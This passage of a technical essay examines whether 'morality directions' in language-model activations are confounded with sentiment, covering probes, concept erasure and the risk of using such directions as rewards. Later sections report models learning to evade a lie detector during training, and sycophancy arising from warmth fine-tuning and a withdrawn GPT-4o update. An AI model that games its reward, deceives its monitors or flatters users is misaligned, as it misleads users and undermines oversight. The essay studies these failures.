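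Questions about other people's conduct are less open to this explanation. In one test, the model had to call an everyday action good, acceptable or wrong, and the story came in the system prompt, the general instructions that precede the question. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones raised the probability that Qwen3 4B would answer "It's wrong" by over 15%, but they had no significant effect on GPT-4.1. On longer posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, unpleasant stories made Gemma 3 4B 4.45% more likely to condemn everyone involved than neutral stories did, and GPT-4.1 was again unaffected.

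Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect, and made two of them more sensitive to it. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect in the clear-cut scenarios but did not remove it. Shaw and colleagues also tried pictures, such as beautiful scenery or garbage, on two models. The largest average difference between unpleasant and neutral pictures was only 1.56%.

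The same stories could test a morality direction directly. Averaging only over the tokens that describe the act would show whether the story's mood carries over to the act. An average over the whole prompt would include the rest of the story, so a pleasant picnic could raise the average even if the model kept the act separate from the mood.

### Emotions added to the act

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* varies the emotion of the person who acts. The researchers used short phrases to make two altered versions of each situation, one with one of six positive emotions and the other with one of six negative emotions. For example, someone buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, while "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated the original and both altered versions separately. The table gives the mean change in acceptability, on a scale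 from 1 to 7, for 4,678 situations on which people tend to disagree, taken from the same Reddit forum.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

If the models simply added up the pleasantness of a text, the first column would be positive and the second negative throughout. Qwen3 8B and both Llama models clearly fit this pattern. In GPT-OSS and Qwen3 30B, negative emotions raised acceptability slightly on average. The shifts in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were small.

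The effects of individual emotions follow valence even less closely. Joy, pride and relief could lower acceptability, whereas remorse raised it. The researchers suggest that models treat remorse as a sign that the person recognises a wrong, and joy or pride in a questionable act as a sign of callousness. They suggest that relief may show that the person expected trouble and so knew the act was doubtful. If they are right, some of the models' verdicts depend on what an emotion reveals about the person.

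That makes adding an emotion a poor substitute for changing the tone. One of the phrases was "Out of" followed by the emotion, which makes the emotion a motive. Cutting a daughter off from the internet out of compassion is arguably a different act from doing it out of anger, and a good judge might rate the two differently. Compassion produced the largest increases of all the positive emotions, which could equally reflect its pleasantness or an ordinary moral judgement about motives.

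The researchers used a second dataset to test whether the effect of emotion depends on the claim. Each set in it has four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two not. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is one's birthday, but not because one has cheated on him. The researchers gave all four claims in a set the same pair of emotions. The average gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims shrank in 18% to 58% of the sets, depending on the model and the emotion, and the unreasonable claims were rated higher in 3% to 20%. Raising every rating by the same amount would have left the gap unchanged, so the effect of emotion varied with the claim. Some reversals, however, may just be noise in ratings that were close to begin with.

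The comparison with people is less certain than the results for models. Four annotators rated 100 situations, and their average rating rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with a positive emotion and to 4.07 with a negative one. One of the four showed the pattern typical of the models. Each annotator rated all three versions of each situation, so they may have recognised it and repeated their earlier answer, which the models could not do. Shaw and colleagues cite older experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, so irrelevant pleasantness may affect people too.

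### Negation as a test

A direction might respond to pleasant and unpleasant words rather than to the events a sentence describes. Negation can reveal this because it changes a sentence's meaning but keeps almost all of its words. The scores in this example are invented.

| Sentence | Direction that registers single words | Direction that registers what happened |
|---|---|---|
| He helped the injured cyclist. | 1 | 1 |
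| He did not help the injured cyclist. | 1 | −1 |
| He robbed the injured cyclist. | −2 | −2 |
| He did not rob the injured cyclist. | −2 | 0 |

This design also crosses two qualities, the verb and negation. For the direction that tracks what happened, adding "not" lowers the score by 2 with one verb and raises it by 2 with the other. The average effect of "not" is therefore zero, and only the interaction between verb and negation shows that the direction follows the meaning.

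Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used negation to test probes for harmful and safe statements. Their probes come from contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. The researchers add "Yes" and then "No" to a statement and feed both versions to the model. A linear probe turns each activation into a score between 0 and 1, which they interpret as how far the model accepts that version. Training minimises, for each statement,

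(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to 1. The second pushes the lower score towards zero, so the probe cannot satisfy the first term by giving 0.5 to everything.

Sadiekh and colleagues then compared harmful statements with safe counterparts. In one dataset of 1,250 statements, the two members of each pair differ by a negation, as when one statement calls a group of people inferior and the other denies it. About half of the harmful statements contain "not", and so do about half of the safe ones, so the word alone does not give away the answer. To measure whether a probe accepts or rejects both members of a pair, the researchers used a contradiction index:

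p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

In the paper's example of a clear separation, the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one 0.14 and 0.86. The index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If the probe accepts both statements, with "Yes" scores of 0.85 and 0.88, the index rises to 0.77. A second measure, polar consistency, checks whether accepting the safe statement goes with rejecting the harmful one to the same degree. It turns negative if the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements.

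As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed the contradiction index by 0.322 and polar consistency by 0.274 on average. The two measures differed much less (by 0.073 and 0.030) between negated pairs and pairs that worded the contrast differently. The probes in these models therefore depended on the meaning of "not", at least in the layers that separated harmful from safe statements well enough for the comparison.

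Many layers did not separate the statements as clearly as in the example. In the larger models, 28% of layers separated them with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in the smaller ones. Even among the layers of the larger models that reached this accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41. A probe that gave 0.5 to every statement would score 0.5, so the typical successful layer was closer to that probe than to the example.

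Passing a negation test is also weaker evidence of moral content than it may appear. The added "Yes" and "No" make the probe sensitive to agreement, which is also a problem for the valence–assent axis. And negation usually reverses a sentence's sentiment along with its moral meaning. Denying that a group is inferior is kinder and more pleasant than asserting it, and the sentiment direction of Tigges and colleagues already reflected context in phrases like "Don't doubt it". To separate morality from sentiment, the test would need negations that change only one of them. "She did not win the raffle" is less pleasant than "She won the raffle" but describes no worse conduct, so both should get the same moral score.

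## Whether the moral part can be measured and separated

If a morality direction responds to sentiment as well as moral content, it is hard to measure the moral part and subtract the rest. Researchers can easily compute a percentage from the angles between directions, but the percentage is hard to interpret because the angles do not show which part is moral.

### What a cosine of 0.26 measures

The six moral-foundation directions of Reblitz-Richardson had a mean cosine of 0.26 with one another. To turn this into a share, suppose that each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a part s, common to all six, and a remainder r of its own. Suppose also that the remainders are at right angles to s and to one another. In the inner product of two directions, every term with a remainder then vanishes:

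(s + r₁)·(s + r₂) = s·s = |s|²

The cosine therefore equals the squared length of the shared part, which makes up 26% of each direction's squared length and leaves 74% for the remainder. These percentages are approximate because the cosine varied between pairs of directions, from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority at a typical layer.

The first principal component of the six directions accounts for about 38% of their squared length. This figure follows from the same cosine of 0.26, so it is not stronger evidence of a common core than the cosine itself. The component contains the whole shared part and a sixth of the remainders, and 0.26 + 0.74/6 is 0.38. Even six unrelated directions would give 17%.

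The share also depends on how the researcher obtains the directions. In the first layer of the smaller model, the mean cosine was 0.22 for probes but 0.41 for differences of means. The choice of neutral sentences matters even more. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral qualities with a single pool of 40 neutral sentences, the mean cosine between their directions was 0.53, compared with 0.013 when each sentence had its own neutral counterpart. Estimation errors, by contrast, make directions look more separate than they are. If each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, and the errors were unrelated, a measured cosine of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of 0.26/0.8², or 0.41.

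Part of the common core may come from the dataset. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions from vignettes that psychologists had written and tested on people, with five vignettes for each foundation. In the 7.3-billion-parameter model, directions for different foundations had a mean cosine of 0.41 when computed from the original sentences, while directions for the same foundation computed from the two datasets had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Five vignettes give a noisy estimate, which explains some of the gap. The rest suggests that sentences from one source share features besides their moral content, such as a style.

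Even an exact figure of 26% would put no limit on how much of a direction is affect, meaning emotional content of any kind.

| Shared part | Remainders | Affective share of each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Moral | 0% |
| Affective | Moral | 26% |
| Moral | Affective | 74% |
| Affective | Affective | 100% |

The third row is a realistic possibility. Offences against sanctity tend to disgust people, while cruelty arouses pity for the victim, so each foundation could add its own emotion to a common moral core. Yu and colleagues found that care and sanctity remained distinct in nearly all of their 14 model variants, but a difference between pity and disgust would explain this as well as a difference between two moral concerns. Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral comparison does not settle the question either. Of its six qualities (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic),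 only sentiment is affective, so their average cosine does not show whether several emotions would have a part in common.

The moral and sentiment shares of a direction's squared length are also not well defined when morality and sentiment overlap. Suppose the true moral direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the sentiment direction. It is entirely moral by definition, yet 25% of its squared length lies along sentiment. Counting that quarter as moral or as sentiment is a choice of convention, and a sentimentalist might choose differently from a realist.

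Sentiment can make up a small share of the direction and still have a large effect on the scores. For example, a direction might be 90% moral and 10% sentiment by squared length, while the texts vary five times as widely along the sentiment part as along the moral part. The moral part then contributes 0.9 × 1² = 0.9 to the variance of the scores and the sentiment part contributes 0.1 × 5² = 2.5, so sentiment accounts for 74% of the variance.

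### Subtracting a direction

The simplest way to clean a morality direction m is to estimate a sentiment direction v of length 1 and remove the component of m along it, which is called projecting v out:

m′ = m − (m·v)v

Removing the component of m along v leaves a direction orthogonal to v, so moving an activation along v no longer changes its score. Ablating v from every activation and leaving m unchanged gives the same scores.

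In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that they separated happiness from politeness by subtracting a politeness direction from a happiness direction. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen text of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original happiness direction separated happy texts from unhappy ones with an AUC of 0.912, but it also separated polite texts from impolite ones with an AUC of 0.793. After the subtraction, the AUC for happiness rose to 0.988 and the AUC for politeness fell to 0.560. A language model had generated the texts for the purpose, which probably made the two qualities easier to separate than in ordinary prose.

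It is easier to remove a concept from one direction than from all of a model's activations. Radwan and colleagues also built a valence axis for the model Qwen3-4B from nine very short stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral. They averaged the activations over 50 paraphrases of each story and took the first principal component of the nine averages. Scores along this axis separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUC of 0.832, even though no reviews were used to build it. A classifier trained on the full activations reached 0.909, and it still reached 0.907 when the researchers projected the axis out and retrained it.

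The loss was larger than for random directions, so the axis did contain information about sentiment, but nearly all of that information was also available elsewhere in the activations. By contrast, Tigges and colleagues found that ablating one sentiment direction removed most of the model's above-chance accuracy on reviews. They studied older models and trained nothing after the removal, so the model could use only its existing mechanisms. A new classifier can be trained on whatever traces remain. Projecting one valence axis out of the activations therefore does not guarantee that a morality probe trained afterward is free of valence.

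### Erasing a concept

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that closes this gap for linear classifiers. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. Its goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can use the altered activations to predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess. For a concept with two values, such as pleasant and unpleasant, this requires the two groups to have the same mean activation. LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as

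r(x) = x − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix. Read from the right, the formula centres the activation and whitens it, so that the data vary equally along every axis. P keeps only the component along which the two groups differ, Σ^{1/2} undoes the whitening, and the result is subtracted from x. With a two-valued concept, the method removes at most one direction of the whitened space. It can succeed where the valence axis failed because it computes that direction from the labelled texts themselves, whereas an axis from nine stories leaves the means of positive and negative reviews apart.

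Despite this guarantee, a non-linear classifier may still recover the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can also tend to rank one group above the other, because groups with equal means can have differently shaped distributions. If the pleasant texts score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and the unpleasant ones all score 0, both groups average zero, but a random pleasant text outscores a random unpleasant one three times out of four.

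A more serious problem arises when sentiment and morality go together in the data, because LEACE then removes part of both. Consider the toy model in which moral value and sentiment lie at right angles along u and v and have a correlation of 0.8. Most pleasant texts are about good deeds, so the means of the pleasant and unpleasant groups differ by 2v + 1.6u. LEACE has to remove the whole difference. Within the plane of u and v, only one score survives:

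x·u − 0.8(x·v)

On the same examples, the AUC for telling good deeds from bad ones falls from 0.92 along u to 0.64 along the surviving score. On balanced texts, changing bad conduct to good raises that score by 2, but changing unpleasant wording to pleasant lowers it by 1.6, so the erasure has replaced a bias toward pleasant wording with a bias against it.

A variant called SPLINCE erases the concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the main task's label, here the moral label. In the toy model this can only magnify the surviving score, because any other score in the plane would still reveal the sentiment. A better remedy is to compare pleasant and unpleasant texts within each moral class. Among good deeds, the means of the two groups differ by exactly 2v, which gives the true sentiment direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise distinguishes guardedness over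 all texts from guardedness within each class of the task. The comparison relies on the rarer texts, such as pleasant accounts of bad deeds, and real datasets may contain very few.

An overlap in the model's geometry is less of a problem than a correlation of this size. If the examples are balanced and u and v have a cosine of 0.3, projecting v out of u leaves 91% of u's squared length.

### Why probes remove too much

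Other erasure methods rely on trained probes. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), RLACE trains a linear predictor to recover the concept and a transformation to prevent that recovery. Iterative null-space projection trains a probe for the unwanted concept, projects out the probe's direction, and repeats both steps with a new probe each time. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that iterative null-space projection can destroy the information that the researcher wants to keep.

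They prove that a probe for the unwanted concept may use the main task's features, even when the concept and the task have separate features and the concept's own features predict it perfectly. This can happen because standard training favours a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

Suppose the examples nearest a sentiment probe's boundary have a sentiment and moral value of both +1 or both −1. A boundary based on sentiment alone is at a distance of 1 from them. A boundary that weights sentiment and moral value equally is at a distance of 2/√2, or 1.41. Training selects the second boundary because it is farther from the examples. A sufficiently pleasant account of a bad deed does not prevent this. For example, an account with a sentiment of +3 and a moral value of −1 is also 1.41 from the second boundary. The resulting "sentiment" direction is half moral, although sentiment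 alone would have given the same accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on classifiers trained on data in which the unwanted concept took only one value, so it could not help them with their task. One of these classifiers detected whether a sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Removing the concept should have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. But whenever contradiction and negation were correlated in the probe's data, repeated projection eventually reduced accuracy to chance. In two other tasks using Twitter posts, accuracy fell below 60%.

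Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a test with artificial texts, changing the unwanted concept already shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25% by the time accuracy began to drop. The projection had mixed the two kinds of feature, which made a classifier that had not used the concept depend on it.

These results also undermine the common inference that a model relied on sentiment if its moral accuracy drops after a researcher removes "sentiment". The accuracy may instead drop because the probe's direction contained moral information. Kumar and colleagues propose checking for this by training a moral classifier only on texts with the same tone and applying the removal to it. A sound method should not affect this classifier. They also suggest replacing probes with pairs of texts in which only the unwanted concept changes, but this removes only the aspects of the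 concept that the pairs cover.

### Transfer between kinds of moral judgement

Another way to look for common content is to test a probe on a kind of judgement it was not trained on. Xu and colleagues did this with the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark. A deontology probe classified 67% of the virtue scenarios correctly, but a commonsense probe classified only 51% of the justice scenarios correctly, which is close to guessing. The probes' confidence stayed high even when they failed.

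Xu and colleagues ran checks after submitting the paper and found that the probes depend on template wording, which weakens this evidence against a single good–bad dimension. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly. Steering along the probes' directions also changed whether the model preferred answer A or answer B without making its ethical answers more accurate.

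A probe can also fail to transfer because its threshold is misplaced. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for authority and loyalty were almost useless as classifiers on short narrative dilemmas, but the directions for all the foundations still scored the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs. All the scores had shifted with the style of the text, so the old threshold no longer fell between the two groups. The commonsense probe's 51% on justice could have the same cause. Measuring the transfer by AUC would test this, because AUC needs no threshold.

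Good transfer between two moral probes does not prove that they share moral content either. Radwan and colleagues built axes for 20 concepts, including fear, sarcasm, urgency and concreteness, and tested each axis on the texts for every other concept. The mean AUC was 0.97 on an axis's own concept and 0.83 on the others. They scored each axis in whichever orientation gave the higher AUC, which inflates the second figure. Even so, transfer between two moral probes is evidence of something specifically moral only if it is considerably better than their transfer to unrelated concepts.

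### Readable and used information

Even if a researcher could perfectly separate morality from sentiment in a model's activations, the model might not use everything the researcher can read there. *Decoded but Unused* (2026), submitted to an ICML 2026 workshop, examined this difference with 100 dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. The researchers wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each dilemma and asked Gemma 3 4B whether the actions were justified. They compared the base model with the instruction-tuned one.

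| Measurement | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a probe for sympathetic or condemning framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Shift towards "Yes" in the sympathetic version | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Cosine between framing and judgement directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The shift is the change in the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" ("Yes" minus "No"). The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The framing direction is a difference of means, and the judgement direction is the difference between the output weights for the two answers. A probe could detect the framing in both models, but only the tuned model's answer depended on it. Disabling ten attention heads in the tuned model reduced the shift by 59%, while disabling ten random heads had little effect.

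The base model's result may also have arisen because a base model continues text and may not treat a question as something to answer. Its preference for "Yes" or "No" would then not be a verdict that the framing could have influenced. The comparison still shows that high probe accuracy does not establish an effect on the output. Similarly, a probe might easily detect the sentiment of an account of a crime even if that sentiment played no part in the model's verdict.

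*Decoded but Unused* also tested whether the tuned model responds to pleasantness in general. The researchers wrote 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25, the direction between these had a cosine of 0.022 with the judgement direction, compared with 0.307 for the moral framing. With the question about justified actions added, the cosine was −0.007. If the judgement direction tracked general valence, these values would have been more similar. However, descriptions of bad meals are far less emotional than descriptions of massacres, so the pairs do not rule out an effect of emotional intensity.

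The moral framings differ in content as well as tone. In one sympathetic version, the perpetrator of a mass killing explains why he saw no alternative, while in the condemning version a refugee boy describes the destruction of his village. Such differences can properly affect a verdict. In ten dilemmas that kept register, length and emotional vocabulary constant, the shift was still 10.78, which suggests that emotive words caused little of it.

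The framing direction had a less specific effect on the output. It aligned with "Yes" and "No" but also with pairs such as "good" and "bad" or "true" and "false", with a mean cosine of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". A direction measured just before the answer can therefore look like a general good-bad axis even when moral information moves the model along it.

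### Pairs that differ only in valence

The best control for testing whether the common part of the moral directions is moral or merely emotional would be a set of matched pairs that differ in valence but not in morality. Reblitz-Richardson identifies this as the easiest way to find out, but did not run it. The pairs would have to resemble the moral ones in every other respect, including their number, their matched neutral twins and the strength of the emotion.

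| Emotion | Charged sentence | Neutral twin |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | The fog lifted and the whole valley blazed with autumn colour. | The fog lifted and the road to the valley came into view. |
| Grief | The old dog died in his basket on Christmas morning. | The old dog slept in his basket on Christmas morning. |
| Disgust | The milk slid out of the carton in green lumps. | The milk came out of the carton in a thin stream. |
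| Fear | The lift dropped four floors and stopped in the dark. | The lift went down four floors and stopped at reception. |

A researcher would compute one direction for each emotion and then three averages: the mean cosine among the moral directions, the mean cosine among the emotional ones, and the mean cosine between the two sets. If each set consists of a common part plus unrelated remainders, the cosine between the two common parts is

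(mean between the sets) / √(mean among moral × mean among emotional)

Suppose the emotional directions have a mean cosine of 0.30 with one another and 0.14 with the moral directions. The cosine between the common moral part and the common emotional part is then 0.14/√(0.26 × 0.30), or about 0.5, where 0.26 is the mean cosine among the moral directions. A quarter of the squared length of the common moral part therefore lies along the common emotional part. A cosine near 1 would mean that emotional charge explains nearly all of the common moral part, and a cosine near 0 that it explains almost none. What remains of each direction after the common part is removed needs a separate comparison. If the disgust direction is closer to sanctity than to the other five foundations, some of what distinguishes sanctity is disgust.

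For a polarity direction, the pairs should contrast a pleasant event with an unpleasant one, such as a train arriving early and a train breaking down. People would rate how pleasant each event is, and the researcher would choose pairs of good and bad deeds with the same gap in pleasantness as the event pairs. If the deeds differ by 3.0 along the morality direction and the train events by 0.9, valence accounts for about 30% of the difference between the deeds. This figure would hold only for texts like those in the test, but unlike a share of squared length, it would measure how much of a moral score can come from a difference with no moral content.

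The luck pairs of Liga and colleagues could be a starting point. Strongly negative examples without moral content will be the hardest to write, because people who read about a terrible accident soon wonder who caused it and who should have helped. Annotators would therefore need to rate the pairs for moral relevance as well as pleasantness.

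## What the confound does when the direction becomes a training target

A morality direction that also picks up a little sentiment causes a few errors when researchers use it only to score existing texts. If a model is trained to raise its own score, the score can become badly wrong, because writing more positive text may be the easiest way to raise it.

### Training on a model's own concept of goodness

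Some proposals for making AI systems safe would turn a system's own concept of goodness into its goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth imagines researchers who can read a model's internals well enough to find its concept of whatever people want it to pursue, and also a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to reach it. The researchers would then make that concept the search's goal. Commenters on the post doubted that capable models contain a search process that works equally well for any goal.

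A related proposal rewards the system in proportion to how strongly its activations express a concept such as human flourishing, rather than changing its internals directly. An obvious way to apply this to a language model is to compute a morality direction and train the model to write texts with a high projection onto it.

Both proposals depend on finding the right concept. If researchers look for "human flourishing" by recording a model's activations on videos of people talking about it, they may instead find the concept of people talking about flourishing. A morality direction that is partly sentiment is a slightly wrong target. Wentworth thinks such a target would be disastrous for a superintelligent system but probably acceptable for a moderately intelligent one.

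### Why a good measure can be a bad target

In the toy model, lopsided examples gave a direction with weights of about 0.78 on moral value and 0.62 on sentiment. Leave out the noise, and let moral value m and sentiment s vary continuously, each with a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The score of a text is

score = 0.78m + 0.62s

The score's covariance with moral value is 0.78 + 0.62 × 0.8 = 1.276. Its variance is 0.78² + 0.62² + 2 × 0.78 × 0.62 × 0.8 = 1.767, so its standard deviation is 1.329. The correlation between the score and moral value is therefore 1.276/1.329, or 0.96, and the score would look very good to a researcher who compared it with human moral ratings.

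Now let training change the texts, so that moral value rises by a and sentiment by b. The score rises by 0.78a + 0.62b. Assume that the cost of each change grows with its square, because small adjustments are easy to learn and large ones are hard. A model can probably learn to add a friendly phrase more easily than it can learn to give better advice, so let tone be ten times cheaper to change than conduct:

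cost = 10a² + b²

Training that gets the largest rise in score for a given cost has to balance the two. A tiny increase in a adds 0.78 to the score for every 20a it adds to the cost, and a tiny increase in b adds 0.62 for every 2b. If one of these rates were better than the other, shifting some effort towards it would raise the score at no extra cost. At the optimum, they are equal:

0.78/(20a) = 0.62/(2b)

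This gives b = 7.95a. For every unit of moral change, the score gains 0.78 from conduct and 0.62 × 7.95 = 4.93 from tone. Tone therefore accounts for 4.93/5.71, or 86%, of the gain.

When training raises the score by one point, moral value increases by only 0.18 and sentiment by 1.39. Before training, a text that scored one point higher had a moral value 0.72 higher on average (1.276/1.767), so someone who expected this relation to hold would overestimate the moral improvement by a factor of four. The correlation of 0.96 held for texts in which good conduct and pleasant wording went together, but training can produce texts in which they don't.

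The figure of 86% depends on the assumed difficulty of changing tone and conduct. If they were equally hard to change, tone would account for 39% of the gain. If tone were a hundred times easier to change, it would account for 98%. Real texts can also become only so warm, and after that further gains have to come from conduct or from another easily changed quality that the direction registers, such as politeness.

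### Steering, filtering and rewards

Besides rewarding a high score, researchers can steer with a direction or use it to filter training data by keeping the texts that score highest. The table shows what accompanies each extra point of score in the toy model under each use.

| Use of the direction | Change in moral value | Change in sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.78 | +0.62 |
| Filtering | +0.72 | +0.70 |
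| Reward | +0.18 | +1.39 |

Steering pushes the activation along the direction itself, so the mixture of morality and sentiment is fixed in advance. Filtering chooses among existing texts, where the two qualities are still correlated. Training with the direction as a reward leads the model to produce new texts, which change mostly in whichever quality is easier to increase. Good steering results are therefore weak evidence that a direction would make a good reward.

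*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, describes a way to filter training data. The researchers computed directions for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They projected the replies in a training set onto these directions and compared them with the model's own replies to the same prompts. A large difference predicted that training on the data would strengthen the trait, so a developer could remove the worst examples before training. The comparison cancels the effect of the prompt but not of the reply's tone. If a sycophancy direction partly registered warmth, the filter would discard kind, truthful replies along with flattering ones.

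When a probe serves as a reward, a model may also learn to score well on the probe without behaving any better. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave studied a similar setup, using a lie detector to help determine which answers to reward. In some runs, the models learned to deceive in ways the detector missed, with deception rates above 85%. With a more accurate detector, or a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, training produced honest models instead.

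### Training for warmth

Those who consider the confound disabling can cite two cases where developers or researchers trained models towards something like warmth or approval. Neither case trained on a morality direction, so they show how training for tone and approval can affect a model rather than how training on a mixed moral score would.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real user conversations. They instructed it to make the replies warmer but keep the meaning and the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

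The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions, with error rates rising by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

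The researchers tested several other explanations. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Their scores on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics stayed about the same, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 points on one of these tests. The researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warm wording, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, however, that warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

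They offer two possible reasons for the effect. In human conversation, people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warm wording and agreement go together in the text that models learn from. Human raters may also reward warmth over correctness during training. If the first explanation is right, warmth brings agreement with it because the two occur together in the training text, just as a morality direction picks up sentiment because morality and sentiment occur together in the examples.

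#### A challenge from unaltered conversations

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is the main cause. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three small models on it, once with the original replies and once with warm versions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the four kinds of question that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

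| Model | Misconceptions, original replies | Misconceptions, warm replies | General knowledge, original replies | General knowledge, warm replies | Medicine, original replies | Medicine, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

The average loss is 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones, so warmth did not increase the loss. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions.

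The two studies can both be right. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and only small models, which may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-style comparison on models with at least 32 billion parameters, which lost little accuracy when fine-tuned to be cold. The study by Shi and colleagues also provides little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy. On their test, the three models gave a non-sycophantic answer in only 4% to 6% of cases before any fine-tuning, so warmth could hardly make them worse.

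Some of their other results count against warmth. They built a smaller training set to match the tasks in their tests and had GPT-4o answer each prompt twice, once warmly and once in a tone that depended on the task, such as direct for mathematics or firm when a user pressed for agreement. They then measured honesty on 125 items that check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The models trained on the uniformly warm replies scored lower than the others in all three families, by 15 points for Llama, 29 for Qwen3 and 7 for DeepSeek. With so few items, the smallest gap could be due to chance. The two sets of replies may also differ in more than tone, because GPT-4o wrote new answers for each.

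Shi and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment that comes closer to using a tone direction as a target. They trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for empathy, plus terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, but the model recalled fewer facts and became less honest about its beliefs. They did this only once, so the result needs repeating.

#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

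In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

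This resembles the toy model, in which the score is a good guide to quality until training raises it by some easier means than improving quality. But OpenAI combined several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, and called its diagnosis an early assessment. So we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up reward.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trial measured whether users liked the model, which was close to what the new reward had encouraged, so it couldn't show that the model had become too eager to please. Similarly, if a morality score rises with friendliness, a developer can't use it to tell whether a model has become more moral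 or only friendlier.

### Do good traits improve together?

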